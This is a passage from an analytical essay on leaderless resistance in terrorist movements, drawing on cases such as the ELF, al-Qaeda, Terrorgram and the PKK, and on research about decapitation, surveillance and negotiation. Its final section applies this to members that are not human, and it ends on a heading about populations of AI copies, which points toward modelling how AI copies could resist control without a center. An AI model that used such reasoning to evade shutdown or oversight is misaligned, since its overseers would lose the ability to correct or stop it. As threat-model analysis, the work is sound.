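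These figures are some of the best evidence for the weaker part of Beam's assumption, that people who share an outlook will choose similar targets without orders. But they probably exaggerate how well leaderless resistance worked. Garfinkel notes that people claim an attack only after it has happened, so nobody would have claimed one for the ELF if it had killed someone by accident. The same people also carried out many of the attacks. Only 39% were isolated incidents, and a single cell, which called itself the Family, was responsible for more than 20.

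Chermak and colleagues could identify and study only the 59 people who were convicted. The table groups them by the number of offenses linked to each. If three people were convicted of one arson, the arson counts as three offenses.

| Offenses per person | People | Total offenses | Share of all offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 22% |
| 2 | 13 | 26 | 18% |
| 3 or 4 | 7 | 24 | 16% |
| 7 to 15 | 7 | 65 | 44% |

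Seven people account for 44% of the offenses. The ELF seems to have depended heavily on a few people who attacked repeatedly, although Garfinkel was right that a leaderless movement needs only one attack from each participant. About 79% of the offenders belonged to informal groups, and only 5% acted alone. This evidence suggests that the ELF was mostly small groups of friends, with few of the isolated strangers described in the doctrine.

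The evidence has a large gap, though, because police made an arrest in only about 34% of the incidents. Someone who commits ten arsons with friends has more chances to be caught than someone who commits one alone, so the people behind the unsolved attacks may have been closer to what Garfinkel described.

The ELF also had something like a center. Its press officers received anonymous claims of responsibility and passed them on to journalists, and Garfinkel thinks these officers were the most likely reason for the group's success. For *Notes to the underground*, Brown (2020) interviewed former ELF affiliates and examined how public claims of responsibility helped organize the underground. So the cells did communicate, in a sense, but only through public messages. A press office is easier to replace than a commander because a cell could send its message straight to a news outlet, as happened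 after an attack in Pennsylvania in 2003.

Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, argues that leaderless resistance helped the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) draw on more people, as well as protecting it from the police. Radical environmentalists disagreed about politics, and an organization would have had to settle those disagreements or split. The ELF asked people to agree only that the destruction of nature had to stop. A shared outlook this narrow is easier to achieve. People who hold it can pick similar targets, but they would have trouble agreeing on what to demand or when to stop.

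### How an informer broke the Family

The Family carried out its attacks between about 1996 and 2001, mostly in the Pacific Northwest. One was a fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, that caused about $12 million in damage. The police made no progress for years. The Seattle Times' *An activist-turned-informant* (2006) describes how they got a lead after a fire at a car dealership in Eugene, Oregon, in March 2001. A woman reported that a local guitarist named Jake Ferguson had stolen a vehicle, then withdrew the report. A few days later, another woman came to the police station and asked about the stolen vehicle and the fire. The police had never heard of Ferguson before, and until her visit they had no reason to connect the stolen vehicle with the fire.

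In 2004 the FBI merged seven investigations into one, Operation Backfire. By September Ferguson was cooperating. He traveled the country with a hidden recorder and persuaded at least six of his alleged accomplices to talk about what they had done. Arrests began in December 2005, and the FBI's *Eco-Terror Indictments* (2006) announced charges against 11 people over 17 attacks. The FBI put the damage at up to $80 million, while Deshpande and Ernst (2012), in *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States*, say only that it was more than $40 million. Ten members received sentences of three to 13 years in 2007, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (2012).

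The doctrine is meant to defeat informers, but it protects cells only from one another. The Family had more than a dozen members who knew each other well, so one person could expose most of the group. The white supremacist Alex Curtis, a prominent advocate of leaderless resistance, made the same mistake with four associates in San Diego. The police recruited one informant with information about the group and had another befriend one of its members. By contrast, Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and several abortion clinics, had no accomplices who could inform on him. He evaded the FBI for five years, until a rookie police officer caught him looking for food in a dumpster.

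Network analysis was also useful against the Family, despite Garfinkel's doubts. START's *Law Enforcement Efforts to Counter Violent Extremism* (2012) reports that investigators used software to chart links between people and adopted fuller network methods late in the operation. Observers thought the operation would have gone faster if investigators had adopted those methods earlier. This fits Garfinkel's reasoning better than it first appears, because the Family had plenty of internal links to map. The case does not show that the same methods could have found the next cell.

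It is hard to credit the arrests with the large fall in the group's activity that START associates with them, because the Family's known attacks stopped in 2001, more than four years before anyone was arrested. The Seattle Times also says that attacks in the Northwest had ebbed before investigators returned to the dealership fire. Nationally, Chermak and colleagues count nine ELF and ALF incidents in 2002 and 28 in 2003, the most in any year, even though the movement's most active known cell had already stopped. This is good evidence that the cells did not depend on one another, and so it supports the claim that no single removal will stop a leaderless movement.

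The number of incidents fell sharply in 2006, just after the arrests, and stayed fairly low until 2010. If the other cells were independent, the arrests could have affected them only by frightening them. Most of the defendants faced decades in prison if convicted. Nearly everyone in Chermak and colleagues' data pleaded guilty, often giving the police leads about others. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, but one drop in one country could have other causes, and START warns against drawing general lessons from the case.

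The investigation was also an expensive way to remove one cell. Jane Quimby, a retired FBI agent who worked on the case, told The Intercept (2019) that it succeeded because it had money and support from management. At the time, the Justice Department treated environmental sabotage as its main domestic terrorism concern. A government can pay for a few such investigations, but it would have to repeat much of the work for each new cell.

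### Whether leaderless attackers had hidden direction

Leaderless movements are useful for comparison only if they were really leaderless, and many researchers doubt that they were. In 1990 El-Sayeed Nosair assassinated Rabbi Meir Kahane in New York. The police thought he had acted alone, but according to Garfinkel, 47 boxes of evidence from his apartment indicated that he belonged to an international movement planning further attacks.

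In *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, an interview with Wiener (2019), the historian Kathleen Belew says that the doctrine helped white supremacists by making an organized movement of Klan groups, neo-Nazis and skinheads look like a series of unrelated lone attackers. George Michael, who studies the far right, has nearly the opposite worry. In a passage that Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen quote, he says that leaderless resistance is largely a construct of scholars and journalists, who see a larger plan behind violence that is often just disorganized. Both could be right about different attacks, since some attackers may have hidden accomplices and others may never have heard of Beam.

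Researchers define leaderless resistance differently. Joosse (2014) reviews the definitions in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*. In 1997 Jeffrey Kaplan wanted proof that the doctrine had inspired an attacker, so he hesitated to include McVeigh. Garfinkel looked only at structure, and Pressman held that leaderless resistance need not be a conscious choice. Jessica Stern thought that the white supremacist version was "not really leaderless". Hsu and Low (2010), in *The Leaderless Social Movement Organization*, call "leaderless" a misnomer because every organization has a leader to some degree. They distinguish leadership that inspires from leadership that plans and coordinates, and they call a group leaderless if it has little of the second kind.

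Sweeney tested the concept against a single case in *Leaderless Resistance and the Truly Leaderless*. Earlier research had settled on four criteria:

- Leaderless resisters cannot be members of the organization they represent.
- Leaderless resistance is a tactic of an organization.
- Its purpose is to protect members and leaders from prosecution.
- It arises when an organization has failed.

Sweeney compared these with the manifesto of the Phineas Priesthood, a white supremacist idea with no organization behind it, whose followers make themselves "priests" by committing violence. From this comparison, Sweeney concluded that the concept of leaderless resistance is theoretically problematic and that researchers too often treat lone wolves and leaderless resisters as the same. Sweeney wants them to distinguish people who follow a leaderless concept or group from people who develop their own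 ideology outside any group.

A manifesto is weak evidence about how its readers behave, and one case cannot settle a definition. But the test shows that all four criteria assume an organization exists or once did, so they fit Beam's Klan groups much better than a movement that never had one. If most known cases are remnants or offshoots of organizations, they are a poor guide to a population that starts with no center.

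The fourth criterion also makes the doctrine's record hard to judge. In 2007 August Kreis, who led one faction of the Aryan Nations, announced a "historic" switch to leaderless resistance. By some estimates he had about a dozen followers. A movement that gives up on organization because it is already failing will probably keep failing, whatever structure it adopts. The same selection problem affects studies of decapitation, and here it makes leaderless resistance look worse than it would if strong movements also tried it.

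### Sageman and Hoffman on al-Qaeda

The best-known argument about hidden direction concerned al-Qaeda. In *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, described three waves of militants. The first had fought the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and the second had joined Osama bin Laden in the 1990s and received training. The third, which appeared after 2001, consisted of local groups that recruited themselves and copied their predecessors without orders. Sageman thought these groups had become the main threat, but that the movement would limit itself because al-Qaeda could no longer choose its recruits, since anyone could claim its name, and the attacks did not add up to a strategy. He worried that too harsh a campaign against the movement would bring it new recruits just as it was dying out.

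Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, attacked Sageman's book in *Foreign Affairs*. He accused Sageman of treating local groups as the entire threat and of writing off al-Qaeda as an organization, even though its leaders were still active in Pakistan. Sageman replied that Hoffman had substantially misrepresented the book. Jihadica's *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman* argued that the two agreed on more than the press suggested. Both accepted that some local groups had no operational connection to al-Qaeda and that its leaders were alive and at work in Pakistan. Hoffman and Sageman differed over how strong those leaders were and how they were connected to the people who fought in their name. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, also questioned Sageman's claim that the internet was changing how terrorists interact.

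Some later evidence favored Hoffman, including documents showing that bin Laden had a role in planning attacks. There is also evidence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen organized the attempt to blow up an airliner over the United States in December 2009, although the passenger who carried it out appeared to be acting alone. Joosse reports that the terrorism researcher Raffaello Pantucci distinguishes people like this passenger, whom an organization sends out alone, from lone wolves, who have some contact with militants but no orders, and from loners, who only claim to belong to a movement.

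Other attacks look more like Sageman's third wave. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. He had emailed the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen, but according to one analyst, Awlaki "barely gave Hasan the time of day". In May 2013 President Obama said that al-Qaeda's core was on a path to defeat and had not directed that year's bombing of the Boston Marathon.

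Hoffman was probably right about al-Qaeda in 2008, and Sageman was right that some attackers needed no help from it. The Fort Hood and airliner attacks looked similar from the outside because each had a single attacker and a connection to Yemen. Only private messages and intelligence showed that one had an organization behind it, so an early judgment that an attack was leaderless deserves little confidence.

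### How online networks changed the doctrine's prospects

Beam expected computers to spread his message, but few people had one in 1983. Kaplan (2022) says in *No Longer Alone* that the idea became a reality only with Windows 95. Berger argues similarly in Defense One that leaderless resistance had failed, but that the internet has given it a second chance. Mareš also finds that the doctrine achieved little until the mid-2010s. Several people then carried out far-right attacks alone, many of them in 2019, in New Zealand, the United States and Germany. Some of the attackers named earlier ones as their inspiration, which is close to Beam's suggestion that people would follow the example of whoever acted first.

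Berger thinks this is because leadership has become distributed. Older movements had one or two prominent people who influenced a large following, whereas many people in an online community each have a little influence, so removing any one of them achieves less. Berger thinks such communities can still be fought. When companies close a forum, most of its users may find another, but past studies suggest that repeated moves wear a community down. This implies that the community depends more on its forum than on any one member, at least for a while.

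Commentators disagree about whether the new attacks vindicate Beam. Fair Observer's *Lone Wolf Attacks Prove Louis Beam Was Right About "Leaderless Resistance"* (2019) points out that the FBI and other agencies have been unable to identify attackers in advance. That supports Beam's claim about secrecy, but he also wanted to defeat the government. Berger doubted that massacres helped white nationalists, who in 2019 were getting more of what they wanted from ordinary politics. He also said it was too soon to know whether the attacks would ever amount to a resistance. Mareš adds that it is unclear whether all the attackers saw themselves as part of a resistance.

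The internet may also have weakened the shared outlook on which the doctrine depends. Beam's readers got a single consistent story from a journal like *The Seditionist*. Ware and Waldo (2022), in *Ideological Leaderless Resistance in the Digital Age*, argue that people now assemble a personal ideology from many sources. Their main example is a teenager who considered Jews his primary enemy but killed two people at a gay bar in Bratislava, Slovakia, in October 2022. Ware and Waldo expect this mixing of beliefs to produce more violence, against a wider range of targets, with little chance of strategic success. The mixing makes it easier to find people willing to attack but harder to predict what they will do, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on everyone reacting in the same way.

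Ware and Waldo describe the Bratislava attacker as acting alone, but American prosecutors later connected him to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network on the messaging service Telegram. In September 2024 they charged two Americans, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, with leading it. According to the indictment, the pair encouraged followers to attack minorities, officials and infrastructure, and circulated a list of people to kill. Prosecutors also linked the network to a stabbing near a mosque in Turkey. If the prosecutors were right, Terrorgram had organizers who suggested particular victims and praised those who acted. They would have done more than Beam proposed to do.

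Arresting such organizers removes people who write propaganda, choose targets and encourage hesitant followers, and their removal may matter a great deal to an isolated teenager. But arrests cannot withdraw material that others have already saved. Their effect on violence is also hard to measure, because such attacks are rare enough that a year with few or none could be due to chance.

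## What groups without a leader give up

Louis Beam recommended leaderless resistance despite its disadvantages. According to premise 5, these disadvantages make groups without a leader weaker than groups with one. "Weaker" could mean that their attacks do less damage, that nobody can control whom they attack, or that they cannot trade an end to the violence for something they want.

### Why networks struggle with difficult tasks

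In the 2000s many scholars thought that networks were better than hierarchies at nearly everything a terrorist group needs to do. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, argued that these scholars had borrowed the idea from research on business without asking whether it suited people in hiding. The paper defines a network as a set of actors who deal with one another repeatedly but have no legitimate authority above them to settle their disputes. Companies in a network can go to court if a partner cheats them, but criminals have to rely on trust, so they mostly recruit people they already know. In one sample of Italian Red Brigades members, 70% had a friend in the group before they joined. In Sageman's sample of Islamist militants, at least 75% had earlier ties of family or friendship. Recruiting this way limits a group's growth to its members'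 acquaintances, who may not have the skills it needs.

Groups without a leader also find it harder to train members and retain what they learn. Fatah, Hezbollah and the Taliban all ran camps where experts taught recruits in person. The men who bombed Casablanca in 2003 trained on weekend camping trips, and only one of their bombs caused mass casualties. Any clandestine group has reason to avoid written records, but one with a headquarters at least has someone responsible for remembering what the group has learned.

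A network may also fail to act on a problem that everyone in it can see. By the early 1880s, the Berlin police had infiltrated the German anarchists and kept arresting the couriers who smuggled in their banned newspaper. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed giving the smuggling to a small commission of trusted people. Rival leaders on the continent reasonably objected that a single distribution center would be easier to attack. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so the old practice and the arrests continued.

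Al-Qaeda is their main modern case. Its leaders closely managed the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 11, 2001. After it lost its base in Afghanistan, local groups started nearly all the attacks linked to the movement, usually against poorly defended targets. Its leaders also lost control over who acted in its name. They had rejected Zuhair al-Tubaiti for a suicide mission, but he later planned his own attack on American ships near Gibraltar and gave away sensitive information after his arrest.

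Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones expected this looser al-Qaeda to become more fragile and to find it harder to attract recruits. They were right about complex attacks abroad, where CTC Sentinel (2025) describes al-Qaeda as a less potent threat than the Islamic State. They seem to have been wrong about growth. According to CTC Sentinel, al-Qaeda has deeper roots in Africa than at almost any earlier time. UnHerd (2026) reports that intelligence agencies put its membership at 25,000, compared with about 500 in 2001, although it has never been clear who counts as a member. But much of this growth is in the affiliates, which have their own commanders.

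The historical cases are also less one-sided than they look. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks, which should have been the most favorable to the view they were attacking. But one of their examples of a network that broke up as it grew is Aum Shinrikyo, whose members depended on a single guru. Hierarchies make terrible decisions too. Al-Qaeda's leaders planned the September 11 attacks, and the group lost its base in Afghanistan as a result. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones themselves call this a failure of strategy.

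Leaders also help groups cooperate with each other, which can make all of them more capable. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, combined data on alliances and decapitation and found that removing a leader can break a group's alliances. Cells with no leaders would presumably struggle to form alliances at all.

### Hierarchy and casualties

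Heger, Jung and Wong (2012), in *Organizing for Resistance*, tested the same idea statistically with more than 19,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010. They argue that hierarchy makes attacks more harmful because one person or body sets the agenda, leaders can punish careless or disloyal members, and members can specialize. The IRA, for example, had a department that investigated failed operations, and its leaders sometimes dismissed units that had planned badly.

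No dataset recorded which groups were hierarchical, so hierarchy had to be inferred from other traits. A group counted as hierarchical if it had one base and provided services such as schools or health care. A stricter measure also required the group to be nationalist. Casualties here are deaths plus injuries.

| Measure of hierarchy | Mean casualties per attack, hierarchical / other | Median, hierarchical / other | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
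|---|---|---|---|
| One base and services | 8.1 / 5.7 | 1 / 2 | 1.9 (about 0.9 to 4.2) |
| One base, services and nationalist | 11.1 / 5.4 | 1 / 2 | 2.9 (about 1.8 to 4.5) |

The adjusted ratios control for other features of the group, the attack and the country, and exclude attacks with more than 1,000 casualties. A ratio of 1.9 means that hierarchical groups caused nearly twice as many casualties per attack as similar non-hierarchical groups.

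Hierarchical groups had a lower median, however, with one person harmed per attack compared with two for other groups. Their higher averages must therefore come from a minority of very harmful attacks. This fits one of the study's arguments, that a hierarchy can choose between large attacks and limited ones. The Basque separatist group ETA, for example, often telephoned warnings so that its bombs would destroy property without killing anyone.

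The regression results are weaker than they first appear. The interval for the simpler measure includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the data cover only about 55 groups. The stricter measure gives a clearer result, but nationalist groups might be deadlier for other reasons, such as greater local support. The measures also misclassify at least one important group, Shining Path. Its largest attack is listed among those by non-hierarchical groups, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones use the group as their example of a cohesive hierarchy. Almost all the "non-hierarchical" groups presumably had leaders of some kind.

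ETA's history illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. In 1961 one ETA cell carried out the organization's first violent action without approval from any other. It hurt nobody, but the Spanish government imprisoned over 100 members and drove another 100 into exile. In the 1970s a faction with separate offices for finance, intelligence and other jobs took over, and ETA became much deadlier, killing an average of 81 people a year between 1978 and 1980. But Spain was becoming a democracy at the same time, which made it easier to organize and carry out attacks.

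Heger and colleagues also attribute a fall in ETA's attacks to the capture of its leaders in March 1992. They mistakenly report no attacks in 1993, when an ETA car bomb killed seven people in Madrid that June. The Global Terrorism Database has almost no records for 1993 because its original compilers lost them.

Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, compared al-Qaeda's core organization, its affiliates and the wider movement of sympathizers. The movement's attacks succeeded more often than the core's but caused fewer casualties. One likely explanation is that small cells attempt simpler attacks, which are easier to complete. If so, giving up a leader does a group little harm when the task is easy and a lot when it is difficult.

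### Lone actors and organized groups

Lone attackers are the extreme case of doing without an organization. Ramón Spaaij collected data on them in 15 countries, covering 1968 to 2010. They carried out only 1.8% of attacks, according to a review by Kenyon. They killed an average of 0.62 people per attack, compared with 1.6 for all attacks, according to War on the Rocks.

Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, combined Spaaij's data with data on group attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. Phillips summarizes the results in Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016). The average group attack killed almost one person, and the average lone attack killed about half as many, but in the United States lone attackers were usually deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism. The police can monitor the phone calls and internet traffic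 that an organized attack requires, but they have less to monitor if an attacker confides in nobody.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one exceptional country, the United States, which differs from the other 14 in more than its policing. Phillips notes that easier access to high-capacity weapons might explain why American lone attackers also kill more people than those elsewhere.

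Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2021), in *An Empirical Examination on the Severity of Lone Actor Terrorist Attacks*, objected that comparisons like these include groups that never meant to kill anyone, so they limited their study to 230 American attacks in which somebody died. For every death caused by a lone attacker, members of formal or informal groups caused about 0.6. For deaths and injuries together, the figure was about 0.3. The difference in deaths alone was marginal in most of their comparisons.

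Restricting the data to fatal attacks solves one problem, but it also leaves out attackers who tried to kill and failed. Suppose lone attackers and groups each make ten attempts. Two of the lone attackers' attempts kill five people each, and eight of the groups' attempts kill three people each. Lone attackers would look deadlier if only fatal attacks were counted, with five deaths per attack compared with three, even though they killed ten people in total and the groups killed 24. If lone attackers fail more often than groups, the study would overstate how dangerous they are.

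Even so, these results are a serious objection to the claim that groups without a leader are always less capable. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* says that foreign groups now mostly inspire attacks there rather than direct them, and that individuals still carry out lethal attacks. It also says that jihadist plots and attacks have been few since the Islamic State lost its territory. The reversal in lethality per attack is therefore compatible with few deaths overall.

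### When communication becomes too dangerous

Enders and Su (2007), in *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They model a group that has to trade off security against communication. When the government gets better at penetrating networks, the group reorganizes to be harder to penetrate, which changes the type, complexity and success rate of its attacks.

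A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why complexity matters. Suppose the police intercept each message about an attack independently with the same probability, and the attack fails if they intercept even one.

| Chance of intercepting each message | Simple attack, 5 messages | Complex attack, 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% succeed | 37% succeed |
| 5% | 77% succeed | 0.6% succeed |

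Better surveillance makes simple attacks somewhat harder and complex attacks nearly impossible, so a government that watches communications closely will face mostly simple attacks. Under such surveillance, a group gives up less by having no leader, because the attacks that need one would probably have failed anyway.

Secrecy does not always favor loose networks, as the ten-member star showed. Everton and Cunningham's *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* reports that some researchers expect secretive groups to be centralized because a message that passes through many people is easier to compromise.

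Members without a leader may also make poor choices about security, even if each of them is sensible. In *Network Externalities and the Structure of Terror Networks* (2010), Enders and Jindapon compare a group whose leader decides how connected it should be with one whose members decide for themselves and may not choose what is best for the group. Suppose a group has ten members, and a new contact between two of them benefits each of the two by 3 but adds a risk that harms every member by 1. The two each gain 2, so they go ahead. The other eight lose 1 each, which leaves the group worse off by 4, a loss that a leader could prevent by forbidding the contact.

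### Control and exposure

A leader who wants to limit violence faces a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person relies on another whose aims or information differ from their own. Terrorist leaders delegate fundraising to middlemen, who may keep some of the money, and attacks to operatives, who may prefer different targets. If middlemen keep a fifth of the money, a leader has to send $10,000 for $8,000 to arrive.

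A company would use accounts, written instructions and inspections to control its staff. Shapiro, in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), argues that these tools make terrorist groups less secure, because each produces records or contacts that a government can exploit. A leader can accept that risk, or stay hidden and let members waste money and commit violence that damages the cause.

In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq. He warned that filming the killing of hostages and attacking ordinary Shiites would lose the movement support among Muslims. American forces obtained the letter and published it that October, although the Iraqi branch denied that it was genuine. If the letter was real, al-Zawahiri's attempt to restrain a subordinate gave the enemy a detailed account of the disagreements within al-Qaeda.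 It also seems to have had little effect, since al-Zarqawi's group kept attacking Shiites.

Leaderless cells send no such letters, so there are none to intercept. But if one cell chooses a target that disgusts the movement's sympathizers, nobody has the authority to tell it to stop.

### Whether weak leadership puts civilians at risk

Abrahms and Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, argue that groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), a summary of the research, Abrahms gives three reasons why junior members have more to gain from such attacks than their leaders do:

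- They may hope to win promotion through atrocities.
- They have fewer resources, so they choose easier targets.
- They have less experience, so they are less aware that killing civilians tends to harden governments against a group's demands.

The first of the study's three parts found that, in a sample of militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, those without centralized leadership were more prone to attacking civilians. In *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, a talk on an earlier version of the research, Stam and Potter (2013) said that the sample had over a hundred groups and that attacks on civilians were just as common when leaders had trouble sending instructions to their members. The second part found that groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective about their targets after drone strikes weakened their leadership. The third is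 a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group that turned to attacking civilians during the uprising that began in 2000. Abrahms and Potter attribute the change to pressure on the group's leaders, which left junior members free to do what they already wanted.

Governments may strike groups that are already changing, so Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership matters*, compared groups' attacks after successful and failed attempts to kill their leaders, as Johnston and Rigterink did. The comparison covered the Afghan-Pakistani and Israeli-Palestinian conflicts. After successful attempts, groups shifted their violence from military targets to civilian ones.

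This shift could come from a loss of capability or a loss of restraint. Suppose a group attacks 20 military and 10 civilian targets in a year. After losing its leader it can no longer organize attacks on guarded bases, so it attacks 5 military and 10 civilian targets. The civilian share has doubled, from a third to two thirds, because the group lost capability, although the number of attacks on civilians is the same. Rowlands and Kilberg's finding that some groups attacked fewer well-defended targets after losing a leader fits this explanation. But Rigterink found that total attacks rose after successful drone strikes in Pakistan, which a loss of capability alone would not explain. Both causes probably matter, but only a loss of restraint makes a group more dangerous to civilians than it was before.

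Some leaders, however, want civilians killed. Al-Qaeda's leaders planned the September 11 attacks, and the Islamic State's leaders openly endorsed massacres. *Militant Leadership and Terrorism in Armed Conflict* argues that formal military training makes leaders less willing to use terrorism. Removing a leader may therefore make a group less restrained if that leader was cautious, but may not if the leader favored killing civilians.

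Abrahms's view that attacks on civilians are usually a political mistake is also disputed. *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a reply to an earlier article of his, says that he rejected strategic explanations without enough evidence and that such attacks can make sense as part of a group's internal politics. If leaders sometimes order attacks on civilians to keep their followers' support, a strong leader will not necessarily restrain the group.

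The theory applies only partly to groups that never had a leader. Junior members cannot commit atrocities to win promotion if there is nobody to promote them, so the first of Abrahms's reasons mostly disappears, although an attacker may still want fame. A shared rule can also restrain members somewhat, as a leader might. The Earth Liberation Front's guideline against harming people may be one reason its known attacks killed nobody. By contrast, many recent far-right attackers shared beliefs that encouraged killing. Without a leader, restraint depends heavily on what the shared beliefs permit, and nobody can change those beliefs quickly if they harm the cause.

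Hierarchical groups caused more casualties per attack, and weakly led groups attacked civilians more often. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. A group without a leader could kill fewer people in total, and so be less dangerous to a government, but still frighten the people living near it because a larger share of its victims were civilians.

### Nobody to negotiate with

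In October 1970 a cell of the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose separatist network, kidnapped a British diplomat. A second cell, apparently not well informed about the plan, kidnapped Pierre Laporte, Quebec's labor minister. The first cell announced that the movement would free both men if the government met two demands. The second cell insisted on all of the movement's demands and threatened to kill Laporte. The government could not know whether meeting two demands would save both hostages or only one. The second cell killed Laporte, and the movement lost its popular support.

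Better communication might not have solved this problem, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones treat it as a communication failure. With a secure telephone, the two cells would have learned sooner that they disagreed, but neither would have had the authority to overrule the other. Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front had a similar problem in the 1990s. Its exiled leaders in the United States and Germany avoided endorsing violence, while leaders inside Algeria refused to reject it. Each side issued statements in the movement's name, and nobody firmly controlled all the armed groups.

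David Cunningham argued in 2006 that civil wars last longer when more groups can keep fighting whatever the others decide. He calls these groups veto players, because any of them can prevent a complete peace. The more veto players there are, the fewer agreements they all prefer to fighting. Each group also finds it harder to judge the others' strength, has a reason to hold out to sign last and get better terms, and may switch allies during the talks. In his data on civil wars since the Second World War, those with more veto players did last longer. The causation may partly run the other way, since a long war gives groups more time to split.

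A truce among many independent cells would be much less likely to hold. If each group independently has a 90% chance of honoring it, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two groups, 35% for ten, and about 0.5% for fifty. But Cunningham's veto players are organizations, usually with leaders who can speak for them, and a cell of three people is too weak to keep a civil war going by itself.

A peace can also survive some violations. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, a splinter group called the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland. The agreement held, partly because the main IRA kept its ceasefire. The British government could settle with the organization responsible for most of the violence and leave the splinter group to the police. A leaderless movement has nobody who can stop most of the fighting, so a government can't reach this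 kind of settlement with it.

### A captured leader who called off a war

Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, led its armed campaign against Turkey from 1984. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999. The PKK kept fighting for several months. In August, Öcalan called on its fighters from prison to stop fighting and leave Turkey, and its commanders complied. The truce lasted until 2004. He called for another ceasefire in 2013, but it collapsed in 2015.

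In February 2025 Öcalan, still in prison, asked the PKK to disband. The group declared a ceasefire within days, and in May it announced that it would dissolve and end an armed struggle in which about 40,000 people had died. In July about 30 of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq.

Öcalan could do this because the PKK was still organized enough to carry out his wishes. Its commanders could order a withdrawal, and its congress could vote to disband. If Turkish agents had killed him in 1999, the PKK might have found another leader, but probably not one who could persuade it to dissolve. This is a reason to capture leaders instead of killing them, and it would not show up in studies of how quickly groups collapse.

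Öcalan's authority does not fully explain why the PKK stopped fighting when he asked. The PKK was losing the war by 1999, and Syria had expelled Öcalan the year before, so PKK commanders had good reasons of their own to stop. Turkey had also put the group under heavy military pressure before his 2025 call. The PKK's return to violence after 1999 shows that a leader's promise may not last if the political process fails. His authority also had limits, because the commander of the main Kurdish-led force in Syria, many of whose fighters had ties to the PKK, said that the 2025 call did not apply to his forces.

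Shining Path's response to a similar appeal was more divided. In 1993, a year after his capture, Abimael Guzmán called from prison for peace talks. Many of his followers accepted the change, but he could not commit those who no longer obeyed him. Óscar Ramírez Durand rejected the talks and continued the war with a smaller faction.

To explain such differences, *Who Can Keep the Peace?* argues that insurgent leaders can start and stop violence when they directly distribute resources that their followers can't get elsewhere, and when those followers have strong ties and norms among themselves. Isolated cells that fund themselves meet neither condition, so even a widely admired author like Beam probably could not end a campaign he had inspired.

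The one advantage of being unable to bargain is that a government cannot capture a leader and pressure him into surrendering for everyone. Some of Guzmán's followers suspected that this had happened to him. This protection may be worth more than the ability to make a deal if a movement wants only destruction, but being unable to bargain is a serious handicap for a movement that wants a change in policy, because the government has little reason to make concessions if nobody can deliver peace in return.

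### Losses that do not depend on human limits

Some of these losses would be smaller if the members were not people. One way to tell which is to imagine a group that has no center but whose members never get frightened, learn instantly, remember everything and trust one another completely.

| Loss | What comes from human limits | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Slow training, unreliable memory, recruiting only friends | Difficulty finding information, duplicated or conflicting work |
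| Restraint | Ambition, anger and inexperience | Nobody can correct a member who misunderstands the aim |
| Bargaining | Distrust between rivals, fear of prison after surrender | Nobody can make a promise for the rest |

The capability losses depend most on human limits. Weekend training would not have handicapped the Casablanca bombers if they could have copied an expert's skills, and perfect trust would have let the Red Brigades recruit strangers. But software also has trouble finding information without a center, so it faces the same trade-off between efficiency and survival even when no human fear or distrust is involved. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones compare two early file-sharing programs. Napster kept a central directory of who had which file. Gnutella had none, so each computer sent searches to its neighbors, which passed them on to theirs, and this was often far less efficient.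 A court order effectively shut down Napster in 2001, but Gnutella had no directory to close.

Conflicting work would also remain, because two perfectly loyal cells can ruin each other's plans if neither knows what the other is doing, as the first kidnappers in Quebec discovered. Enders and Jindapon's problem is harder to classify. It arises because members ignore risks to others, so members who cared only about the group would avoid it if they knew those risks.

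Most explanations for lost restraint involve human motives. Recruits kill civilians for status or revenge, for example. Members without these motives could still interpret a vague goal differently from one another, or keep pursuing it after circumstances had changed. A leader can correct them, but a group without one depends on every member noticing the mistake.

The loss of the ability to bargain depends least on who the members are. Even without rivalry or fear, no member of a leaderless group can commit the others to an agreement. The main exception would be a group whose members were so similar that they all responded to a public offer in the same way. A government could then make peace with each of them separately, but it would have to reach them all and know in advance that they were that similar. It would also have nobody to hold responsible if one of them broke the agreement.

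## Where a population of AI copies still has a center

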